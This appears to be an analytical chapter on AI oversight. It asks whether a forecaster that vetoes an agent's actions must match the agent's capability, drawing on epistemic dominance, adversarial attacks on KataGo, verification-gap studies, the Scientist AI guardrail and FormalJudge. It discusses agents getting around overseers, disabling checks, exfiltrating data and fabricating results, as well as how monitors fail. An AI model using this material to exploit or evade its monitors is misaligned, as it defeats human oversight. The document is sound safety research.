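No forecaster could meet a requirement to be more accurate than the agent about everything, because even true information moves some estimates in the wrong direction. A forecaster that learns that the shop's traffic doubled overnight should raise its estimate of the chance of an outage, but on most such nights there won't be an outage, and the higher estimate will be less accurate than the old one.

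Christiano instead asks which of the two we would trust. Write E₁ for the forecaster's expectations, E₂ for the agent's and E for our own. The forecaster dominates the agent if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Φ stands for whatever we have learned about the beliefs of the two systems. The equation means that, after learning Φ, our best estimate of X is what we expect the forecaster's estimate to be. A property is nice if it is simple to define and, roughly speaking, can be confirmed from approximate knowledge of finitely many estimates. When the equation holds for all the beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to the agent, the forecaster has *epistemic dominance* over the agent.

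Suppose the forecaster puts the probability that the retry rule charges customers twice at 2 per cent, and the agent puts it at 30 per cent. If the forecaster dominates the agent, our estimate should be 2 per cent once we know both figures. If the agent's figure would raise our estimate to 10 per cent, we evidently suspect that the agent has noticed something the forecaster missed, so the forecaster doesn't dominate it.

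### Why a dominating forecaster gives the right reward

Suppose that the agent's reward for an action a is the forecaster's expectation of its true value, E₁[U(a)], and that the agent chooses action a₁ over action a₂. If it maximises its reward, then a₁ has the higher reward, so

E₁[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] > 0

This is a fact about the forecaster's beliefs, so it can serve as Φ. Dominance then gives

E[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = E[E₁[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] | Φ] > 0

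We must therefore expect the agent's choice to be the better action. Because Φ may also include facts about the agent's beliefs, we would still expect this after learning why the agent preferred a₁. For example, the agent could no longer gain by removing the duplicate-payment check. It knows that some customers would pay twice, so a dominating forecaster knows this too and rates the change lower.

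A dominating forecaster would also correct for luck. In the earlier case where noise varied as much as value, a change forecast to earn £1,000 more than average earned only £500 more. A dominating forecaster would have forecast the £500. If we knew to halve its forecast and it hadn't already done so, we would trust our correction over its estimate, which dominance rules out.

The argument assumes that the agent maximises its reward, but training doesn't guarantee that it will take the highest-scoring action every time. The argument also assumes that there is no distribution shift, meaning that the situations the agent meets after training resemble those it met during training. An agent might earn the highest possible reward throughout training and still behave quite differently in a new situation. A forecaster that knew everything the agent knew might not foresee this, since the agent may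 not know how it will react either. A veto is safer than a training reward in this respect, because the forecaster still judges the agent's action when the new situation arises.

The conclusion is also only about what *we* should expect, and we could be wrong. Christiano thinks it is useful despite this. People worry about a capable agent because they have an argument that it will find some way around its overseer, and that argument no longer works if they trust the forecaster over the agent. The agent could still succeed by luck, for instance by acting on an assumption that the forecaster considers silly but that turns out to be true. People may also disagree about whom to trust. The shop's engineers may judge that the forecaster dominates the agent, while the bank does not, because it knows of a fault in its own systems that the forecaster doesn't know about.

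If a developer searches through a very large number of agents, one may also get past the forecaster by chance, even though we wouldn't have expected any particular one to. *Towards formalizing universality* deals with this by applying the requirement to the whole process that produced the agent, including the selection. The forecaster then has to dominate the training procedure as well as the finished agent, which is considerably harder.

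### How much stronger the forecaster would have to be

No single forecaster can dominate every agent, because someone can always build an agent with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the forecaster grow with the computation it judges. He calls a family of forecasters ascription universal if, for every computation, the family contains a member that dominates that computation.

He wants that member to be only slightly more powerful than the computation. His model is the universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown. In a comment he says more exactly that a system with a budget of kn should dominate a similar system with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k is 3, an agent that uses 1,000 units of computation needs a forecaster that uses 3,000, and an agent that uses a million needs one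 that uses 3 million. If the forecaster's budget had to grow as n² instead, those forecasters would need a million and a trillion units. Developers can accept a constant factor, especially if the forecaster scores only a sample of the agent's actions. With quadratic growth, oversight would require too much computation as agents grew, and developers would be tempted to do without it.

Nobody has shown how to achieve this aim. Christiano describes an idealised version, in which the forecaster can optimise perfectly, and a practical one, in which the forecaster uses the agent's own computation as a hint, for example by sharing the agent's weights throughout training. He thought none of his practical candidates were plausibly universal without an additional mechanism.

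### More than parity, and less

Dominance is a stronger condition than parity because the forecaster must know everything relevant that the agent knows, however the agent learned it. To dominate an agent that has chosen an encryption key, the forecaster must know whether the agent computed the key from a secret. It doesn't have to break SHA-256, but it must see what the agent did. Even a highly capable forecaster couldn't do this without a readable record of the agent's computation, which could be enough for a modestly capable one.

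The forecaster also can't ignore methods that work for reasons nobody understands. Suppose a computation searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of training images correctly, then runs that program on a new image. The program may detect a particular curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs. Its success on the training images is a good reason to believe what it implies about the new image, so a dominating forecaster has to arrive at the same information.

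To dominate an agent, a forecaster needs the agent's knowledge but not a full understanding of how the agent works. Someone who fits a straight line to their sales data by linear regression can know everything the line implies about sales without following each step of the calculation. If most of a large agent's workings were like this, a forecaster could dominate the agent without retracing its computations.

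Some knowledge would be much harder to extract. Christiano imagined a computation that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people. The simulation implies a great deal about what the people will do but contains only the positions of atoms. The forecaster would have to find out which patterns of atoms correspond to people and their actions. Christiano hoped that this search isn't much harder than the one that produced the simulation. He was more optimistic about agents that design new agents, because a forecaster that understands the designer also understands why the designer trusts its creation. He worried much more about opaque computations that simply work.

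### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any human. It contains a forecaster, a neural network that estimates who will win from each position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary won the great majority of its games against KataGo, although it plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Its best-known strategy gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo rates as safe until it is too late to save them. Giving KataGo more time to search weakened the attack but did not stop it, and people have learned to win in the same way.

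KataGo doesn't dominate the adversary, even though it is much more capable by any ordinary measure. If KataGo rates its ring of stones as safe and the adversary plays as though the ring can be captured, anyone who has seen the earlier games will side with the adversary.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weakness by training Go programs against such attacks and by using a different type of neural network. The defences helped against the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program. Programs with superhuman average strength therefore still had blind spots that a weaker system could exploit, even after researchers had corrected the known ones.

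The adversaries learned by playing a very large number of games against a fixed opponent, an advantage that an agent facing a veto may lack. If the shop limits how often its agent can resubmit a change and never trains the agent on the forecaster's verdicts, the agent has far fewer chances to find a weakness in the forecaster. An agent trained on those verdicts through reinforcement learning does get those chances.

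### When the outcome depends on what the agent does next

Suppose the shop's agent asks for permission to write to the customer database. Whether granting it harms customers depends on how the agent uses the permission, so the forecaster has to predict the agent's behaviour as well as the payment software's.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can predict an agent's actions from its past behaviour alone. The paper assumes that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and always takes the action that is best according to that model. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it was observed. The observer knows what the agent did there and what happened as a result, but cannot look inside the agent. The environment then changes, and the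 observer tries to identify at least one action that the agent will not take.

In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree exactly with everything the observer has seen. The success rates that follow from them are:

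| | Treatment A | Treatment B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, the other model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, so it cannot rule out either treatment. Matching or exceeding the AI's general ability doesn't solve this problem, because the observer would still have the same records, and those are identical in both cases.

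The severity of the limit depends on the change. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a change that fixes some variable at a known value. Ruling out an action is easier if that value was common in the original environment. If the agent learns that certain things have changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, as does knowing which causes affect which outcomes. Dropping the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational leaves more of them open.

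These results concern what a forecaster can know for certain. A forecaster that can't rule out treatment A may still have good grounds for thinking it unlikely, for instance because similar systems have nearly always preferred B. A copy of the agent could also consider the new situation and see what it would choose itself, but this advantage comes from the similarity of the two systems, not from their equal ability. The results are a stronger argument for giving the forecaster access to the agent's internal model than for matching the agent's capability. Bellot and colleagues similarly conclude that designing and inferring such models is important.

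The outcome can also depend on the forecast. Suppose a change has a 3 per cent chance of doing harm if it runs, the shop blocks anything above 1 per cent, and the forecaster must give the probability that harm will occur. If it answers above 1 per cent, the shop blocks the change and the true chance is zero. If it answers 1 per cent or less, the change runs and the true chance is 3 per cent, so no answer is correct. Christiano acknowledges that his definition of dominance becomes tricky for quantities that depend on the behaviour of the forecaster or the agent. The shop can avoid this particular problem by asking for the probability of harm *if* the change runs, as in the formula P(H | x, a).

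The forecaster can rely less on predicting what the agent will do if it also checks later actions. If every write to the database needs approval, the forecaster can grant write access without knowing how the agent will use it, and judge each write when the agent proposes it. This works as long as the forecaster can recognise the harmful step and stop it in time. If the agent asks to copy the customer database to a server outside the shop's control, the forecaster has to predict what will happen to the data before approving the copy, because the shop can't check anything the agent does with it afterwards.

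## Whether predicting an outcome is easier than finding the action

The shop's forecaster only has to judge the retry rule, not invent it. If judging an action takes much less ability than finding one, a forecaster can be weaker than the agent and still predict the results of its actions. But predicting what an action will cause is a different task from checking an answer. Many people expect judging to be easier because answers are often easier to check than to find, and that reason may not apply to forecasting.

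### Finding, checking and forecasting

Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and tells you only the product. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that recovering the primes is practically impossible, but you can verify a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them and comparing the result with the product.

Suppose a government wants to reduce obesity, and an official drafts a tax on sugary drinks. Finding the proposal is easy, because other countries already have such taxes. A lawyer can check in a day that the draft sets a rate and defines the drinks. Predicting how the tax will change obesity in ten years is much harder than finding the proposal or checking the draft. The effect depends on what manufacturers put in their drinks instead, what people buy instead and what later governments do. Unlike the two primes, which contain everything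 needed to check them, the draft contains none of this information.

The retry rule involves all three tasks. The agent finds the rule, and tests can check that the code resends a charge that timed out. The tests can't show how many customers will pay twice next month, because that depends on the bank's systems, so somebody has to forecast it.

How much ability it takes to find an action depends on the method. An agent that predicts the results of a thousand candidates and picks the best must be good at forecasting, while the forecaster judging it only has to predict the results of the chosen action. But an agent can also find a good action whose effects it could not have predicted, by trying candidates in a test environment or copying a solution that worked elsewhere.

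### The case that judging is easier

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, so people and AI systems can oversee work they couldn't have produced.

Leike's first example comes from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Leike adds that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge work in far less time than it takes to do.

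He also gives figures for academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

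Most of these examples involve judging something after the fact. Spectators read the score of a match in progress, which is much easier than predicting the score of tomorrow's match. Phone reviewers have used the phone, and peer reviewers have the results of the experiments. The mathematical examples don't depend on later events, but only because the answer contains all the information needed to check it. The list is therefore good evidence that checking an answer is easier than finding one, but very little evidence that predicting an outcome is easier than finding the action.

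Leike himself called it an open question whether evaluating code is easier than writing it if the evaluator isn't allowed to run it. Running code that might contain a trojan is unsafe, and he thought that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A forecaster with a veto also has to judge an action without trying it first.

### Will the program stop?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if checking is easier than finding within NP, that doesn't show it is easier in general.

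His counterexample is the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops.

The halting problem is closer to the forecaster's task than any of Leike's examples, because it involves predicting what a program will do if it runs. A programmer can stick to methods they understand, but the forecaster has to predict the behavior of any program it is given.

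In reply, a commenter argued that the overseer can send back any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a simpler one. This would work well for much of the shop's code. For example, the forecaster could refuse any retry rule without a fixed limit on attempts, and the agent could easily add a limit. But a government considering the sugar tax would have to send back every proposal to reduce obesity, because none has obvious effects ten years later.

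The same commenter pointed out that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Wentworth replied that this is true only because nobody expects them to catch all of it. The commenter agreed but thought a meaningful chance of being caught was enough for delegating work to AI. Who is right depends on the kind of harm. The shop can refund customers it charges twice, so it gains a lot from a forecaster that stops most double charging. Stopping most of the changes that would leak the customer database is much less useful, because a single leak is enough to expose the data.

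Another comment placed the safety of plans in complexity classes harder than NP. As with the pictures of cats, there may be no short proof that a plan hides no message. Deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a bid for power may be harder still. The comment compared this to problems in PSPACE, such as deciding who wins certain board games on large boards. One may have to consider every reply to every move, so even a correct verdict may have no short proof. These are worst cases, however, and a forecaster that only has to give a probability can often do well without solving them.

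### Predicting a text and writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Developers train language models to predict the next word in text from the internet. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factor each product to predict the primes that follow. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while a model has to predict the results without running it.

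The primes example depends on the order of the numbers in each line. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply. A forecaster usually works in this easier direction, from a known cause to its effect, and it can read the agent's proposal instead of having to guess it. The argument applies fully only where the outcome depends on the agent's later choices.

The results section is a better analogy for forecasting. Predicting how an experiment will turn out can be much harder than designing, running and reporting it. But this doesn't favour the agent, because the scientists didn't know the results in advance either. If nobody can foresee what the sugar tax will do, an agent that proposes it has no better foresight to exploit. The forecaster's approval could still be a mistake, but making the forecaster as capable as the agent wouldn't correct it.

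Yudkowsky then claimed that predicting all this text is harder than being a human. Several readers disputed that step. One suggested that such comparisons must specify how well the task has to be done, since predicting text is easy to do passably but no one can do it perfectly. The difficulty of a forecast also depends on how precise it must be. To apply its harm limit, the shop only needs to know whether the chance of double charging is above 1 per cent, not how many customers will complain.

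### How often models catch mistakes

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises correct answers and how well it produces them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what affects a model's ability to check answers. They used GPT-4o and 14 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems, and checked solutions by all 15 models. The checking model saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and it reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

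The models recognised correct solutions more reliably when the problems were easy. Zhou and colleagues found that a checking model tends to solve the problem itself and compare the results. On hard problems it often gets its own answer wrong and then rejects a correct solution. It made this mistake in 39.1 per cent of the wrongful rejections they examined on these problems. In these cases the model was solving the problem again, so checking was not a separate, easier skill.

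Whether a model caught *wrong* solutions depended mainly on which model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 per cent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 per cent of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong model with less than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong model's errors weren't simply errors on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

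A forecaster that stays the same would therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes after the shop upgrades its agent. But a stronger agent also makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak agent gets 50 answers in 100 wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong. At the catch rates above, the forecaster would miss 16 of the weak agent's wrong answers and about 8 of the strong one's. The shop is better off with the strong agent as long as its errors are unintended. If the agent intends some of the harm, its harmful proposals may not become rarer as it improves.

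A stronger checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where checking accuracy rose almost in line with solving ability. On the hardest mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using GPT-4o as the checker instead of a 7-billion-parameter model also made little difference when strong models wrote the solutions, because neither checker caught many of the errors. These models are now old, but the same pattern appeared with the larger Qwen3-235B.

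### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

The gap also depends on what a model has learned. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap in *The Future of Facts*. A computational gap arises when solutions are hard to find but quick to check, as in factoring. An aesthetic gap arises when someone can recognise great prose but not write it. A factual gap arises when someone can recognise a name but not recall it.

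To study the factual gap, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, and in most cases the gap closed with further training. Later training on unrelated facts caused recall to collapse, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

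Leading commercial models showed a similar pattern when tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the internet contained very little about an event, models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it but not recall it, and with plenty they could do both. Checking an answer was therefore easier than producing it only when coverage was moderate. The effects of a new action resemble the first case because nobody has written about them yet. A forecaster has to infer them from similar cases, an ability this experiment doesn't measure.

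One result does matter to a forecaster that relies on remembered facts. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer to open questions but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Suppose the shop changes banks and retrains its forecaster on the new bank's rules. The forecaster might state those rules correctly and still approve a retry rule that relies on the old bank's.

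### Predicting which research ideas will work

Several studies have tested forecasting directly, often on machine learning research, where experiments are cheap enough to provide many known outcomes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and let it search older literature. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. It chose correctly in 77 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent before training.

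The untrained model's score is better than it looks, because independent random answers would score only 25 per cent. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Training may therefore have made the model more consistent as well as better at prediction.

The researchers also compared the system with 25 experts on language models. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes each per pair, and their majority vote counted as the answer. The experts were right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Because the sample is small, a 95 per cent interval for the system's accuracy runs from roughly 50 to 77 per cent. The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, about half of them generated by an AI system. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

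Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) obtained a similar accuracy from a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,600 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It picked the better method 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without this training. The main test used methods from the same leaderboards and years as the training data, so the small model may have relied partly on patterns that won't hold for newer work.

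Human researchers had devised nearly all the ideas in these two studies, and neither study tested whether the forecaster could devise any. A model with 8 billion parameters probably could not have invented the thousands of published methods it learned to compare. The results suggest that a forecaster can judge proposals it could not have produced, provided it has a record of similar proposals and their outcomes. General ability still matters, because in the experiments of Wen and colleagues the same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo's score only from 45 to 53.7 per cent.

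### Predicting the results of policies and treatments

The sugar tax is closer to the subject of Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave language models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She used studies whose results appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so that the models could not recall the answers. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

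She measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome. On the 862 questions that were new enough for GPT-6 Astra, half its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 0.8 points. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082, or about 1.2 points.

More capable models generally forecast better, but the differences were small. On those 862 questions, the mean squared error was 0.0299 for GPT-5.1, 0.0226 for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.0213 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is much more capable in general than Claude Opus 4.6 but forecast only slightly better, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a weaker forecaster. The gap may also be small because the plans contain limited information about the results.

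Economists designed these interventions, mostly to help people, and relatively few of the reported effects were harmful, so the study doesn't show how well the models would pick out a damaging policy among good ones. It also didn't test whether the models could have designed the interventions. Its results don't carry over to every field. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), which covers 7,207 registered medical trials, reports only modest skill in predicting results from protocols. Ranges meant to contain the true result 90 per cent of the time did so only 58 to 70 per cent of the time.

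### When the proposer is also the forecaster

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, come closest to comparing the two abilities in the same models. They asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 to propose changes to machine learning programs, write the code and run it. The models produced 288 ideas on eight tasks, and 269 of the ideas were usable. Five models, including these three, then forecast the new score from the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact lines that changed.

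| Forecaster | Also proposed ideas | Variance explained (R²) | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | No | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 0.13 | 69% |

Three of these forecasters had themselves produced the proposals they judged. Kimi K3 proposed a third of the ideas and got nearly all of them to run, yet its forecasts explained only 13 per cent of the variance. It wasn't much worse than Fable 5.1 at carrying ideas out. In a separate test on three tasks, 58 of 66 ideas gave nearly the same result whichever of the two wrote the code. So forecasting the effect of a change was harder for Kimi K3 than proposing and making one. But producing a change that improves the score is harder than producing one that runs, and many of the ideas moved the score in the wrong direction.

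The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about others' ideas. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error. This is mildly reassuring for a developer that uses a copy of its agent as the forecaster, but the models in this test had nothing to gain from a high forecast.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates the size of large changes. When an idea changed the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically forecast about 1.2. But a forecaster that is rightly unsure will always look too cautious when judged on the most extreme outcomes. Regressing actual changes on forecasts instead gives a slope of R² divided by the slope they report, or 0.49 / 0.61, which is about 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 1 standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8. An organization using such a forecaster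 should expect gains to be a little smaller than forecast and its worst failures to be more serious than forecast.

The averages also combine very different results from different tasks. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts explained 81 per cent of the variance on a task with tabular data, but 2 per cent on a leaf-classification task. Half the prompts asked for ideas that would make the score worse, but the researchers wanted plausible proposals, not concealed sabotage. The forecasters also saw the complete change, unlike the shop's forecaster when the agent has switched off a check in another program.

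## Asking only narrow questions about harm

Leading models still have trouble forecasting how much a change will help or hurt, but the shop may not need that forecast to decide whether to block a change. It could ask only, "Will this delete customer data?" Answering that question well might take far less ability than comparing the shop's whole future with and without the change.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

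A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers couldn't foresee its moves but knew it would steer the game towards a win. *Vinge's Principle*, also on Arbital, adds that as a chess program gets stronger, we become surer of the final result and less sure of its next move.

Predicting the winner can take remarkably little ability. Chess organisations give players Elo ratings based on their past results. A player who leads by D rating points has an expected score of

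1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99. Someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can do this calculation.

The forecast relies on a track record and a known goal. Being unable to predict a player's moves is not in itself a reason to expect that player to win. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* notes that we can be equally uncertain about the next move but expect very different outcomes, depending on what we know about how the moves are chosen. For example, we can't predict the moves of someone who plays at random, but we expect them to lose.

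The forecast fails if we are wrong about the goal. A champion who is teaching a child, for example, may lose on purpose. The forecast also fails if the record comes from different conditions. The Go program KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not predict its losses to a much weaker adversary.

Even a correct forecast of this kind gives little information about side effects. We can know that Deep Blue will win without knowing whether it will sacrifice a bishop. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* applies this to a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, which we could expect to succeed without being able to predict the harm it would do in the process. The shop can likewise predict from its agent's record that the retry rule will recover sales, but double charging and the loss of customer data are side effects, and the forecaster needs to know something about the software to predict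 them.

### What a narrow question leaves out

The forecaster needs only one probability to answer the question about customer data. The expected value of a change, however, depends on everything the shop cares about. Suppose that comes down to twenty yes-or-no facts about the outcome, such as whether the checkout page stays up. If each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the forecaster needs twenty probabilities. If the facts interact, for instance because an outage costs more during a sale, it may need a probability and a value for each of about a million combinations (2²⁰).

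The forecaster can sometimes answer a narrow question about harm, such as whether a change could damage the customer database, without working out what else will happen. If neither the change nor anything it sets off can alter the database, the data are safe from it whatever happens to sales. The agent may understand banks and customers far better than the forecaster does, but on this question it has an advantage only if it knows a route to the data that the forecaster has overlooked.

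### The Scientist AI guardrail

The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a forecaster for questions like this, called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training data would record most text as claims ("this manual states that deleted rows can be restored") rather than as facts. The shop should then be able to ask about a harm and get its probability, rather than an imitation of what people would write about it.

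*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how this forecaster could serve as a guardrail for another AI. The forecaster estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and the harm limit applies to that probability. In the shop's rule, for example, "deleting" records could mean only erasing them, or it could also include moving them to an archive that nobody can open.

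In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues use log-odds to compare the risk of releasing an output with that of withholding it:

Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

If Δ is negative, they count it as zero. If it reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the output.

Suppose the chance of losing customer data this month is 0.1 per cent if the system withholds a change and 0.3 per cent if it releases it. The odds roughly triple, so Δ is about 1.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the change. If the chance rose from 30 to 30.2 per cent instead, Δ would be less than 0.01 and the change would pass, although the probability of harm would rise by the same 0.2 percentage points. The rule is therefore stricter about harms that are otherwise rare than about harms that are already likely. It also relies on withholding being the cautious choice, which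 it may not be if the agent is halfway through moving the database. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs a conservative default action for such cases.

Although the guardrail only has to forecast specified harms, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires it to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", so that the agent can't easily circumvent it. The proposal would also let the guardrail spend extra computation on finding and closing loopholes while it runs. The capability requirement is a precaution against an agent that looks for ways around the guardrail, and it doesn't show that a weaker forecaster would fail on proposals from an agent that isn't looking for any.

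### What the theorem covers

The 2026 paper proves a theorem about the risk that training produces a *dangerous* forecaster, not about how the forecaster's ability compares with an agent's. To define "dangerous", Bengio and colleagues imagine an ideal forecaster that draws exactly the right conclusions from the training data and its starting assumptions. A real forecaster is dangerous if, by the ideal forecaster's estimate, using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit compared with always withholding.

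The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

P(the forecaster is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Untrained forecasters, which have random settings, can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous forecasters in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous forecaster would be at most one in a million.

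Assuming C is finite, the proof takes a few lines, so the main question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards the forecaster for the effects of its answers. They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires its guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If one forecaster in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

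Bengio and colleagues are right not to assume in the theorem that the mistakes are independent, since one false belief, for example that flattery is harmless, could cause a forecaster to make all 10,000. In the extreme case where the mistakes always occur together, the share is one in a hundred again. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established that R is small for a specific scenario, and that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Testing could show that R is too large, but it couldn't prove that R is small.

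The argument is also weakest for the kind of harm the shop asks about. It covers harms that take many errors or very large ones, but a single approved command can delete a customer database. If a slightly low estimate is enough for the forecaster to let that command pass, the argument gives little reason to think that forecasters that make such an error are rare.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes that result from too little data or computation, or establish whether the data are good enough to recognise the hazard. Suppose the shop's new storage provider erases all backups when a customer deletes the main copy, and nothing in the training data reveals this. Even the ideal forecaster would then predict that the deletion could be undone, and a real forecaster that agreed with it perfectly would count as safe. But the agent may have read about the danger in the provider's manual. The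 theorem offers no protection in this case, which parity is meant to address, where the agent has information about a danger that the forecaster lacks. Giving this forecaster the manual would help more than making the forecaster larger.

### Turning judgments into checks

Narrow questions have done well in an experiment on judging agents' past actions. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgment of an agent's behaviour into small factual questions. A language model breaks the requirements down into facts to check and finds those facts in the record of the agent's actions. It then writes the requirements as formal rules, and a solver, a program that does exact logical reasoning, checks whether the facts satisfy them.

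In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the booking fails because the hotel stay starts a day too early. A language model that judged the whole record at once might overlook the one-day difference.

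The researchers tested this method on agents that invent results instead of admitting failure. Both judges and agents were Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 or 72 billion parameters. The tests covered all 16 pairings of judge and agent sizes, with 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each agent size.

| Method | Accuracy on 7-billion agents | Accuracy on 72-billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Language models as judges | 78–85% | 62–71% |
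| FormalJudge | 91–96% across all agent sizes | 91–96% across all agent sizes |

Even the smallest judge was more than 90 per cent accurate on the largest agents. Better-organised information explains only part of the gain. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, accuracy on the 72-billion-parameter agents was 63 per cent when the model simply read the record, 72 per cent when it received the record in a structured form, and 94 per cent with FormalJudge.

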